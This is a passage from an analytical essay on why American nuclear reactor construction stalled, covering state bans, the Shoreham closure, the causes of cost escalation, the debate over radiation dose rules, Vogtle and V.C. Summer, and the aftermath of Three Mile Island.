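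Legislators passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have set stricter conditions on the grounds that nuclear power threatened California's land and people. The law was to take effect only if voters rejected the measure. They did so in June 1976 by about two to one, and California got its ban through the legislature's milder law. Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected other proposals to restrict nuclear power that November. Opponents later won votes in Montana in 1978 and Oregon in 1980, but the defeats of 1976 make it hard to describe the early stall as the public's choice.

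Two utilities challenged the California law. A federal trial court struck it down in 1980, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices said that a ban based on safety would have been illegal, but they accepted California's claim that the law's purpose was economic. They declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons. They also noted that California could have blocked each plant separately by finding it uneconomical.

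Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought states should also be free to reject nuclear power because of its dangers. The outcome surprised many observers, according to the editors' summary of Tarlock (1983), *California Need Not Go Nuclear*. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Court upholds state A-plant bans* (1983) that California and seven other states had effectively barred new reactors until someone solved the waste problem.

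The bans came too late to explain the collapse in orders in 1975, but some probably prevented plants that utilities still wanted. San Diego Gas and Electric gave up two planned reactors at Sundesert, in the California desert, in 1978 after the state refused to exempt them from the 1976 law. The trial court found that the utilities in the Supreme Court case would revive their nuclear plans if the restrictions were struck down. The utilities had an incentive to say so, since they needed to show that the law was harming them, but this is still evidence that it changed what they did.

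State utility commissions could discourage reactors without banning them. When a company finished a plant, the commission decided how much of the cost customers should pay. It could disallow spending that it blamed on bad management, leaving shareholders with the loss. This weakened the regulatory bargain that had encouraged utilities to build. Customers would get most of the savings through lower prices if a plant cost less than expected, but shareholders might have to pay for any overrun. A utility could therefore decide not to build a reactor even if it thought the reactor was safe and would probably save its customers money.

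### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, faced almost every kind of opposition. The Long Island Lighting Company announced it in 1965, and the plans and cost estimates changed repeatedly. The figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996).

| Year | Planned capacity | Cost | Completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Not given | $65–75 million (estimate) | Not given |
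| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million (estimate) | 1973 (expected) |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million (estimate) | 1975 (expected) |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million (estimate) | 1977 (expected) |
| Final | 820 megawatts | $5.6 billion | 1983 (major construction) |

The final cost was about 26 times the 1969 estimate for a plant of the same size, or nine to ten times after adjusting for general inflation. It was about 80 times the original estimate, but that figure ignores inflation and the original plan was for a smaller plant. Borrowing costs made up about $2 billion of the total. The company mostly blamed changes in federal safety rules, while state regulators attributed $1.4 billion to the company's mistakes.

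Protesters climbed the fences at the Shoreham reactor on Long Island in June 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Molloy University's *L.I. How Did We Get Here?* explains that the accident also led federal regulators to require better evacuation plans. Utilities normally prepared these plans with local officials, but Suffolk County withdrew from the planning in 1983. Its legislature declared that no plan could protect residents, partly because of the shape of Long Island. People living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland by road. The county had no power to ban the reactor on safety grounds, but its withdrawal denied the company help it needed to get a federal licence.

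The company kept going, and in 1985 the NRC allowed it to test the reactor at up to 5% of full power. Managers expected a full licence and thought waiting would only add to the cost. But even this brief test made parts of the plant radioactive, so dismantling it later cost $181.5 million.

Public opinion and state policy then turned further against the plant. The company's slow response to power cuts after Hurricane Gloria in September 1985 angered customers. In December the state's Public Service Commission ruled that customers should not pay $1.4 billion of the plant's cost. The Chernobyl disaster occurred in April 1986, and in July the legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, with the power to close Shoreham and take over the company.

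The federal government tried to proceed without the county. In January 1986 Roberts, a White House lawyer, noted in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986) that Suffolk was refusing to join the required evacuation exercise. Federal officials tested the company's plan that year without the county and approved it. In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part. This made a licence more likely, so state officials increased their efforts to close the plant.

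The new authority made three offers for the company's shares in the spring of 1988, and the company rejected them all. But the company was close to bankruptcy and needed higher electricity prices, which only the state could approve. Governor Mario Cuomo offered it a deal. The company would hand over the plant for $1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, and in return it could raise its prices by about 5% a year for three years. The two sides signed a final agreement in February 1989, and the company promised never to operate the plant. The NRC granted the full operating licence in April.

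Shoreham was the first completed American nuclear plant to close without opening. Richard Kessel, an opponent who later headed the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have run if the state had not made the deal. Shoreham is therefore the clearest case of a state stopping a reactor that federal regulators were ready to allow. But the state's motives were mixed. The law that created the authority emphasised the plant's effect on electricity prices, while the county had based its refusal on safety.

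Customers bore most of the cost. Shareholders absorbed the $1.4 billion that regulators had disallowed and went without dividends for five years, a loss the company valued at about $1 billion. Customers were to repay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years and also cover $965 million in closure, decommissioning and property costs. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, or 32% of its electricity bill. The company's customers paid 18 cents per kilowatt-hour that summer, almost twice the national average.

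However, customers would have owed most of this money even if the plant had opened, because the company had already spent it, and by 1989 the best time to save them money had passed. Closing Shoreham cost the value of the electricity it would have produced, minus the expense of running it, plus whatever the state spent on closing it earlier than necessary.

### Lower returns after protests

Opponents could also affect a utility's profits without stopping its plant. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2021), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, found that state commissions later allowed lower returns on assets for utilities that anti-nuclear protesters had targeted. The effect was stronger where politicians and regulators sympathised with the protesters. An early draft, *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance* (2018), covered 206 utilities between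 1970 and 1995.

The protesters wanted to stop reactors and were not asking for lower returns for utilities. The study suggests that protests led regulators to examine a utility more closely and find more faults. Regulators may also have judged the utility more harshly or wanted to show that they were protecting the public. Most regulators depended on politicians for reappointment and funding, so they had reason to notice when a utility became unpopular.

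A small cut in returns could make a large investment unattractive. Suppose a utility has $5 billion of assets and investors expect a return of 10%. If the commission allows only 9%, the company earns $50 million a year less than investors expect. Any new plant it builds on the same terms adds to the shortfall, and reactors add the most because they need so much capital. A utility in this position could stop ordering reactors even if no official told it to.

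The evidence for that last step is indirect because the study measured returns, not reactor orders. Protesters may also have targeted utilities whose projects were already in trouble, and those utilities might have received lower returns anyway. Protests in the 1980s also cannot explain why orders collapsed in 1975, although they could have encouraged companies to cancel unfinished plants or discouraged them from ordering new ones.

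### How many reactors did opponents stop?

There is no agreed list of reactors lost to protest or state action, but the clearest cases total ten. Bodega Bay, Ravenswood and Shoreham were one reactor each. Los Angeles gave up another at Malibu, where property owners and geologists had warned about earthquakes. California's 1976 law ended plans for two at Sundesert, and voters in Kern County, California, rejected a plan for four more in a local vote in March 1978.

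Even if opponents had stopped three times as many reactors as counted here, the total would be less than a quarter of the 124 ordered reactors that utilities cancelled. The comparison is rough because companies dropped some of the projects lost to opponents before making a firm order. Opponents also closed some plants that had already operated. In June 1989, voters in Sacramento, California, chose to shut down the troubled Rancho Seco reactor, which their city utility owned.

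Many other plants opened despite opposition. The two Diablo Canyon reactors and the first Seabrook reactor opened after years of protest, and utilities completed Calvert Cliffs and Nine Mile Point 2 after the legal challenges described earlier. Opponents were most successful before construction began or when state officials joined them. Once a company had spent billions of dollars, it usually had good reason to finish, and the federal government usually allowed it to.

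A count of this kind misses the reactors that utilities never proposed because they feared protests, disallowed costs or lower returns. After the Shoreham agreement, Irving Like, an opponent of the plant who sat on the Long Island Power Authority's board, predicted that utilities across the country would be "very mindful" of what had happened. No American utility had ordered a reactor for ten years by then, so Shoreham could not have caused companies to stop ordering them, though it gave them another reason not to resume.

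## Why did reactors become so expensive to build?

State commissions found so much spending to disallow because reactors regularly cost several times what their owners had planned. Safety rules were a major cause because they required builders to add equipment, redo finished work and document each step. But costs were already climbing before the strictest rules took effect, and inexperience, poor site management and interest added to them. The mix of causes matters for the precedent because a cost that regulators imposed for safety is closer to restraint than one that builders caused.

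### How much costs rose

Utilities underestimated costs from the beginning. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a California Institute of Technology study, Montgomery and Quirk (1978) compared utilities' first estimates with the average cost of the plants finished by January 1977. The figures are in dollars per kilowatt of capacity, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year of order | First estimate | Cost of finished plants | Ratio |
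|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |

Inflation explains part of this, since general prices rose by 69% between 1967 and 1976. But the cost of newly finished reactors rose by 136% between 1972 and 1976 alone. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that it would have risen by about 60% if it had only kept pace with construction prices and interest rates, so the rest of the increase came from something particular to reactors.

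The low prices of the 1960s were also misleading. Utilities reported costs of $1.25 billion for 13 turnkey plants, but an AEC model suggests that General Electric and Westinghouse spent about $2.33 billion building them. Montgomery and Quirk treat the implied loss of over $1 billion as an educated guess. Comparisons that start from turnkey prices exaggerate the later increase in costs.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) has the broadest set of cost figures. It covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all those built worldwide. The figures are overnight costs, which leave out interest, in 2010 dollars. Two of the three authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power.

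In the United States, reactors started later cost much more to build. Of those begun between 1967 and 1972, 48 were finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Overnight costs in this group rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500, according to what appears to be a passage from a paper, quoted in the forum thread *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn’t lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident did much worse. A chart in AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a recent analysis by Roger Pielke Jr. based partly on the same data, shows that some of them took 13 to 17 years and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

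Reactors finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long. These ratios overstate the accident's effect. A reactor begun in 1973 falls into the earlier group if it took five years to build and the later group if it took ten, so the later group contains more of the troubled projects. Reactors in the later group also started later on average, when costs were already rising. Some builders still kept costs and delays down after the accident. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, notes that the owner of St. Lucie 2 in Florida finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt.

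Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the data in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He argues that American costs jumped twice, in the early 1970s and the early 1980s, each time after a major tightening of the rules. The first tightening followed the Calvert Cliffs judgment of 1971, and the second followed Three Mile Island. Yet by Nordhaus's figures, reactors finished under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost only about 25% more than earlier ones. Costs roughly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. The two figures compare different groups of reactors, but the gap is wide enough that most of the early increase probably needs another explanation.

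The 2016 paper's main conclusion was that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, since costs rose much less in some countries than in the United States. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, one of the main expenses of a technology that takes so long to build. They also sharply criticized the paper's selection of data. One chart left out West Germany, Canada and India, where nuclear costs had risen, and the French figures came to €73 billion when the full cost with interest was €106 billion. The paper also counted small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose falling costs are a poor guide to the costs of plants ten times their size. In the modern era only South Korea showed a decline, and its figures came from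 the national utility and were not independently audited.

Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the data, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers the figures for download. Their other criticisms weaken the paper's claim about costs worldwide more than its account of costs in the United States. Both sides agree that American costs rose steeply and that Three Mile Island made the problem worse. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is the better measure of whether builders needed more labour, steel and engineering, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor had to pay the interest too.

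### What delay added

Suppose a utility spends a total of C on construction in equal instalments over T years, and borrows each instalment at the end of the year at an interest rate of r. Each instalment is C/T. The first gathers interest for T − 1 years and the last gathers none, so the debt when the plant is finished is:

C/T × [1 + (1+r) + (1+r)² + … + (1+r)^(T−1)] = C × ((1+r)^T − 1)/(rT)

| Construction time | Interest at 5% | Interest at 12% |
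|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.11C | 1.27C |
| 12 years | 1.33C | 2.01C |

Extending construction from five years to twelve adds 22% of the overnight cost (the cost before interest) to the bill when interest is 5%, but 74% when it is 12%. By the end of the 1970s, American utilities faced both long delays and high interest rates. If the overnight cost also rises 2.8 times, a plant that takes twelve years at 12% costs about five times as much as one that takes five years at 5%. Part of that increase is inflation rather than real cost, because lenders charge high rates partly to make up for being repaid in dollars that are worth less.

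Actual interest bills followed a similar pattern. According to government figures cited in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. At those shares, the total cost was about 1.5 times the cost before interest for the earlier plants and 2.9 times for the later ones. Montgomery and Quirk, who wrote before the longest delays, gave a lower range of 17% to nearly 30% for interest's share.

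Delay also raises the overnight cost. A project that takes twice as long has to pay its supervisors, engineers and security guards for more years, even if nobody rebuilds anything. Some of the jump in overnight costs after Three Mile Island was therefore the expense of keeping large sites open. Pielke goes too far in attributing the jump to physical rework and redesign on the grounds that overnight cost leaves out financing.

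### Building before the design was settled

Utilities built from unfinished designs, and they kept ordering larger reactors because they expected them to cost less per kilowatt, as larger coal plants had. By the time utilities could learn from the first large plants, dozens of others were half built.

Under these conditions, new safety rules could force very expensive retrofits in both unfinished and finished plants. For example, if regulators decide that installed pipes need stronger supports, engineers must recalculate the loads, a crew must replace the supports, and inspectors must approve the result. Electricians who need the same space have to wait until that work is done.

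The AEC estimated that the safety and environmental changes it ordered between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 million to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant ordered in 1973. That was $90 per kilowatt, or roughly 15% of what utilities in early 1975 expected such a plant to cost. The estimate covers changes to the design, so the delays that came with them would be extra. Estimates for some retrofits were much smaller. A trade magazine reported in 1971 that new requirements for emergency cooling would add $4 million to a typical reactor, and Montgomery and Quirk cite another $12 million for changes such as new water intakes and quieter equipment.

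After Three Mile Island, the NRC added hundreds of requirements for fire protection, backup cooling, containment and shutdown systems, and applied them to unfinished plants as well as new ones. Pielke calls such changes during construction the best-documented cause of rising American costs. But Pielke's evidence is the 2.8-fold increase from the 2016 paper, so this is a newer reading of the same data rather than independent support.

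Some of the rework had causes other than regulation. Montgomery and Quirk cite reports that poor initial design contributed to rebuilding at Indian Point 2 in New York and Surry 1 in Virginia. Suppliers also struggled with the rush of orders. In a trade magazine's 1970 survey of the causes of late plants, labour trouble affected 28 plants and licensing 25. Late delivery of pressure vessels, the heavy steel containers that hold the core, affected 21, and public opposition affected 16.

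Montgomery and Quirk conclude that bottlenecks of this kind caused most of the cost increases before 1970, and that changes in licensing and safety standards caused most of them afterwards. They based this on the history of the industry because they thought the data were too poor for a statistical test. An earlier statistical study that they discuss found that plants with longer licensing reviews cost more, while plants with longer construction times did not. Difficult reviews may have led to more design changes, or utilities may have spent more to rush construction and make up for lost time.

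Many supporters of nuclear power blame high construction costs on a lack of standard designs. American utilities chose their own suppliers and engineering firms, so a crew seldom built the same plant twice. Nordhaus thinks this explanation is overrated, because Westinghouse and General Electric supplied most American reactors and each worked from one basic design. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested the explanation on the four standard designs that each reached more than 8 gigawatts of American capacity, and found that costs rose within all four. The first plant built was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth.

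That result shows that ordering the same reactor again was not enough to make American plants cheaper. It does not show that standardisation is useless, because two plants with the same reactor could still have different buildings, pipework and sites. Another study, which Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, found that standardisation reduced costs in the United States and France.

### Supervisors, engineers and idle workers

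Manufactured products usually get cheaper as their makers gain experience. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Forecasts for nuclear power commonly assume a rate between 1% and 10%. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated an actual rate of −115% from 107 American plants, so the cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

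To find out why, they examined government estimates of the cost of building one common type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and in 1987. The estimates divide the plant into 61 items. Some are direct costs, meaning the materials, equipment and labour for physical parts such as the turbine. Others are indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, administration and testing. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase over those eleven years. The paper's abstract makes the more cautious claim that "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware contributed over half.

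Much of the extra money went to engineers in head offices, who redesigned parts, placed orders and revised schedules. Some also went to supervisors on site, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance. This pattern fits repeated changes of plan better than increased use of concrete.

The estimates do not settle who caused the changes. In 1988, the officials who compiled them first cited the spread of safety regulations and technical standards. They also listed rework, designs that reached the builders too late, demands for extreme precision, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these could result from regulation, bad management or both. For example, a company that expects the rules to change again may hire more engineers than the current rules require, and no accounting category separates the effect of regulation from that of management.

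Nuclear construction crews also became less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel they installed per hour of labour fell by about 40%, and the concrete by about 50%. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Productivity fell across American construction, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction.

According to interviews with workers, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and organisation. They waited for tools and materials, found the work area too crowded, or could not start because another trade was in the way. A survey at six plants attributed 27% of the unproductive time to missing tools and materials, which has little to do with safety rules. But quality-control paperwork also slowed the work. In the 1970s the NRC set more specific standards for steps such as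 pouring concrete and testing reinforcing steel, and began to station inspectors permanently at construction sites.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to estimate how safety rules affected the cost of one part of the plant, the airtight containment building of steel and concrete. Its direct cost per kilowatt more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, about 40% to other declines in workers' performance, and the remaining 30% to research and development, mainly a new Westinghouse design.

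The 30% for safety covers direct costs for a building that made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. It leaves out safety improvements that engineers built into the design. Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor without pumps or operators. Each layer then had to stand by itself, and the steel became five times as thick. The study counts that change as research and development, although it was partly meant to improve safety.

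Nordhaus makes a similar point about reactors in general. On this view, regulation adds to costs mainly through the extra steel, concrete and backup systems in modern designs, rather than through fees and hearings. The true share for safety is therefore likely to be higher than 30%, but nobody has measured it for a whole plant. In MIT News's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, Trancik, the study's senior author, said the common problem was a lack of resilience to changing conditions, including changing rules. Late design changes to suit a particular site caused many of the excess costs.

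### The dispute over radiation rules

Some critics blame one principle behind the rules. Jack Devanney, an engineer who has promoted a new type of reactor, argued this in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, set out the argument in a review the next year.

One explanation for the cost begins with the linear no-threshold model, which regulators use to estimate the harm from radiation. The model assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. If 100 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) gave one person in 200 a fatal cancer, 1 millisievert would give one to one person in 20,000. Regulators combine the model with a rule that plants must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable".

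Devanney and Crawford argue that together these leave regulators no natural point at which to stop requiring more protection. If every dose does some harm, reducing the dose further always has some benefit, and the only limit is what the industry can reasonably afford. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make reactors 20% cheaper than coal plants. Regulators can then ask the industry to spend the 20% on further protection, because it can pay and still compete. Any saving is used up this way, so nuclear power never becomes cheaper than its rivals.

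Judging safety by what an industry can afford is a real danger, but it explains only part of the rise in costs. If regulators stopped at the point where reactors could still compete, costs would rise to the level of coal and stay there. Devanney's own estimates, as AI Impacts reports them, put American nuclear power at $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour and coal at $50. Something else must have raised costs further, and the obvious candidates are delays and changes during construction. Many of the expensive retrofits were also meant to prevent accidents, whereas the rule on reasonable exposure mostly concerns the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation.

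Scientists disagree about whether small doses of radiation do any harm. Below about 100 millisieverts the evidence is weak, because any extra cancers would be too few to detect among the many that have other causes. Some researchers think cells repair the damage, which could make small doses harmless. The AI Impacts essay *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* gives its author's impression that scientific consensus is against the NRC's model.

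Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue the opposite in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They wrote it that November, after the president had issued an order attacking both the model and the exposure rule. They note that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the International Atomic Energy Agency have all reviewed the alternatives and kept the model. Some studies suggest that small doses are less dangerous than the model assumes, and others suggest that they are more dangerous. Guerra and Khlaaf say that critics cite only the reassuring studies and have no tested replacement for the model.

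Guerra and Khlaaf's defence of the exposure rule depends on the word "reasonably". Fixed limits, such as an average of 20 millisieverts a year for workers in many countries, rule out doses that are too dangerous for ordinary operation. Below those limits, a plant must weigh the benefit of each further reduction against its cost and social effects. Some reductions will be too expensive to justify, so the rule as written does not require endless spending. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that some regulators and companies may minimise doses without weighing the cost, but they want to correct that practice and keep the principle. They also attribute the industry's good safety record to strict practices and regulation rather than to an inherently low risk from radiation.

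Guerra and Khlaaf's reading of the rule is a good answer to the claim that it has no limit in principle, but a weaker answer to the claim about cost, because they say that many other factors cause delay without estimating how much each one adds. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Devanney and Crawford describe how regulators behave and Guerra and Khlaaf describe what the rule requires of them. To decide between them, researchers would need records of what American plants spent on reducing small doses and how much exposure that spending prevented.

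### Did safety rules multiply costs by nine?

In a case study, AI Impacts makes a much larger claim about safety rules as a whole, blaming the NRC's increasingly strict regulations for a steep rise in construction costs. By its figures, costs were nine times higher for reactors begun in the late 1970s than for those begun in the 1960s, and construction times were 2.4 times longer. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger calls this a regulatory ratchet, in which officials keep adding and tightening rules but rarely relax them, until new plants become uneconomical.

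AI Impacts' figure of a ninefold increase in cost is possible for the worst projects but too high for a typical one. Nine times the cost of a reactor begun in 1967 would be about $5,400 to $8,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Some of the last American reactors cost that much or more, but St. Lucie 2 cost $3,100, and the median increase after Three Mile Island was 2.8 times. AI Impacts does not say whether it adjusted its figure for inflation, which would make a large difference over that period.

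The larger problem is that the claim attributes nearly all of the increase to regulation. Suppose costs did rise from 1 to 9. If safety rules caused 30% of the increase, as Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate for the containment building, costs would still have risen to 6.6 without them. If the rules caused two-thirds of it, costs would have risen to about 3.7 without them. Safety rules could explain the whole increase only if supply bottlenecks, unfinished designs and bad management had added nothing to costs.

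AI Impacts also uses a smaller estimate of regulation's effect when it calculates what the United States gave up. It assumes that better regulation could bring American construction costs down to South Korea's, which are about a quarter as high. That is still a very large effect, and it depends on regulation being the only important difference between the two countries.

The essay on technological temptations adds that reactors were getting cheaper through experience, in the usual way, until about 1970, when rules and opposition interrupted the learning. The data do show an early decline, but it comes from demonstration reactors and from turnkey plants that manufacturers sold at a loss, so it is poor evidence that large reactors would have kept getting cheaper.

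The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that safety rules were probably the largest single cause of rising costs after 1970, both directly and through the delays and redesign they led to. The rules could have turned many reactors from good investments into bad ones without multiplying costs by nine, because a difference of 20 or 30% might have been enough for a utility to choose a coal plant instead.

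### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

American utilities later tried again under better conditions. By then the NRC had created a single licence for building and running a plant, and it could approve a standard design in advance, so utilities could settle most safety questions before they began construction. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina each planned two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors under this system. The AP1000 used large sections that workers assembled from factory-made modules, which should have reduced the work on site.

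Costs still went far over budget. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned both reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners finished theirs, but according to Pielke the price reached about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. That was 2.5 times the first estimate of $14 billion. Plants begun after 1970 had done even worse, with overnight costs that exceeded estimates by an average of 241%, or about 3.4 times the original figure.

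Productivity was very low at both sites. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The modules did not solve the problem because they needed extra quality checks, and workers, many of whom lacked training, still had to weld them together and add pipes and cables.

These projects count against the idea that slow licensing was the main obstacle, since reforming it did not make reactors affordable. They are weaker evidence about the effect of safety standards, which remained strict. The containment building, for instance, has to withstand the impact of an airliner, which limits how much concrete and reinforcing steel engineers can remove. In a model by Eash-Gates and colleagues, automating much of the construction work would cut the containment building's 2017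 cost by about a third, but the building would still cost 30% more than in 1976.

Recent estimates assume that the next reactors will be cheaper. In 2025 the Energy Information Administration put the overnight cost of a new large reactor at $7,821 per kilowatt, about half of Vogtle's full cost. Part of the gap exists because overnight cost excludes interest, but the rest depends on builders avoiding Vogtle's mistakes. The AEI opinion article *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* argues that they can, because the second new Vogtle reactor benefited from experience with the first and cost much less.

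One pair of reactors on a shared site is weak evidence that experience lowers costs, and the four earlier American designs showed the opposite pattern. But if experience does lower costs, the stall itself caused part of Vogtle's expense, because no American utility had started building a reactor for about 35 years and most of the people who knew how to build one had retired.

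## Did accidents, opposition or weak demand end American orders?

A utility that doesn't need more power won't order a reactor at any price. American demand for electricity stopped growing at its old pace in 1973, and reactor orders collapsed within two years. The accident at Three Mile Island came four years after the collapse, so it cannot have ended the boom, though it made unfinished plants harder to complete and a recovery less likely. Concern about safety had been raising costs well before the accident, which helps explain why utilities cancelled far more nuclear plants than coal plants. The American case therefore only partly meets the test that concern about harm must have caused the restraint.

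### The accident and the licensing pause

The accident began on 28 March 1979. After a minor malfunction, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, partly because the control room had no clear indicator of the valve's position or of the water level around the core. Much of the core melted as a result.

*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, describes several days of confusion. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, and some federal experts wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble might explode inside the reactor. Little radiation escaped. A team from three federal agencies estimated that nobody outside the plant received as much as 100 millirems, a fifth of the yearly limit for a member of the public. The team expected about one additional fatal cancer among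 people living within fifty miles. Some opponents of nuclear power called such estimates a whitewash and predicted hundreds of deaths or more.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that human errors had turned a minor incident into a major accident, and it blamed poor training, badly designed controls and a failure to pass on warnings. A similar sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but an operator stopped it in time by closing a valve. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned other plants. The commission considered calling for a halt to new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority.

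The NRC stopped issuing permits and licences while it prepared new requirements. Carter endorsed the pause in December 1979 but urged the agency to end it within six months, saying that the country did not "have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power". On 28 February 1980 the NRC allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to load fuel and run low-power tests at its first Sequoyah reactor. The disruption continued because the agency kept many staff on safety reviews. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) counted about 11 nearly complete plants that had no licence.

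Besides the changes to equipment that raised construction costs, the NRC adopted a rule on emergency planning in August 1980. The agency would no longer license a new plant without a satisfactory plan to protect people from direct exposure within about ten miles of the plant and from contaminated food within about fifty miles. Several members of Congress warned that a state or county could now block a reactor by refusing to plan, as Suffolk County later tried to do at Shoreham. In three close votes, the Senate had already rejected a proposal to let the NRC write the plans itself.

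The accident, which damaged a unit only a few months after it entered commercial service, also showed utilities the financial risk of owning a reactor. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report, warned that a disabling accident could cost several billion dollars and that insurance covered only a fraction of the risk. A company that avoided reactors for this reason was protecting its shareholders, so its motive does not meet AI Impacts' definition.

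### What the polls showed

Americans had worried about nuclear power before the accident. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39% believed that a failure at a plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion, which is physically impossible. Yet 63% in a Harris survey that year wanted more plants. Walker reports how opinion changed after the accident:

| Poll | Before the accident | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: build more plants | 69% for, 21% against (July 1977) | 46% for, 41% against |
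| New York Times–CBS: build one in your community | 55% for, 33% against (July 1977) | 38% for, 56% against |
| Harris: build more plants | 57% for (October 1978) | 52% for, 42% against |

The polls differ on how far support fell. The New York Times–CBS surveys were 21 months apart, so some of the 23-point drop may have come before the accident. Harris repeated its question after six months and found a drop of five points. Gallup found that 63% still thought it at least somewhat important to build more plants, and that 65% opposed closing all the existing ones.

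The question about a local plant mattered more to utilities, because every reactor needs a site. A majority would have accepted a plant in their own community before the accident, but a majority objected afterwards. Opponents also drew at least 65,000 people to a rally in Washington in May 1979, more than had attended any earlier American demonstration against nuclear power.

Opinion stayed divided for decades. In March 2019 Gallup found 49% in favour of nuclear power and 49% against, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* With support at that level, a government could have defended an expansion. The polls are therefore more consistent with a public that made reactors politically risky than with one that had decided to give them up.

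### The slump before the accident

The main evidence against blaming Three Mile Island is the timing of cancellations and orders. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In an earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011), they pointed out that utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered after 1973. The last order that led to a working reactor was therefore at least five years old when the accident happened.

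Postponements were an earlier sign of trouble than cancellations. By September 1974, Walker notes, utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors they had announced, ordered or begun building. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 of the 191 and cancelled nine. In March 1978 Business Week wrote that the industry might collapse within ten years.

These figures show that the accident did not cause the slump, but they are weaker evidence about its later effects. A reactor ordered in 1974 and cancelled in 1982, for example, counts among the failed orders placed after 1973, even though the cancellation came after the accident. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) shows that cancellations rose from about seven a year between 1972 and 1978 to twelve a year over the next four years. Interest rates also peaked in those four years, so the accident cannot account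 for all of the increase.

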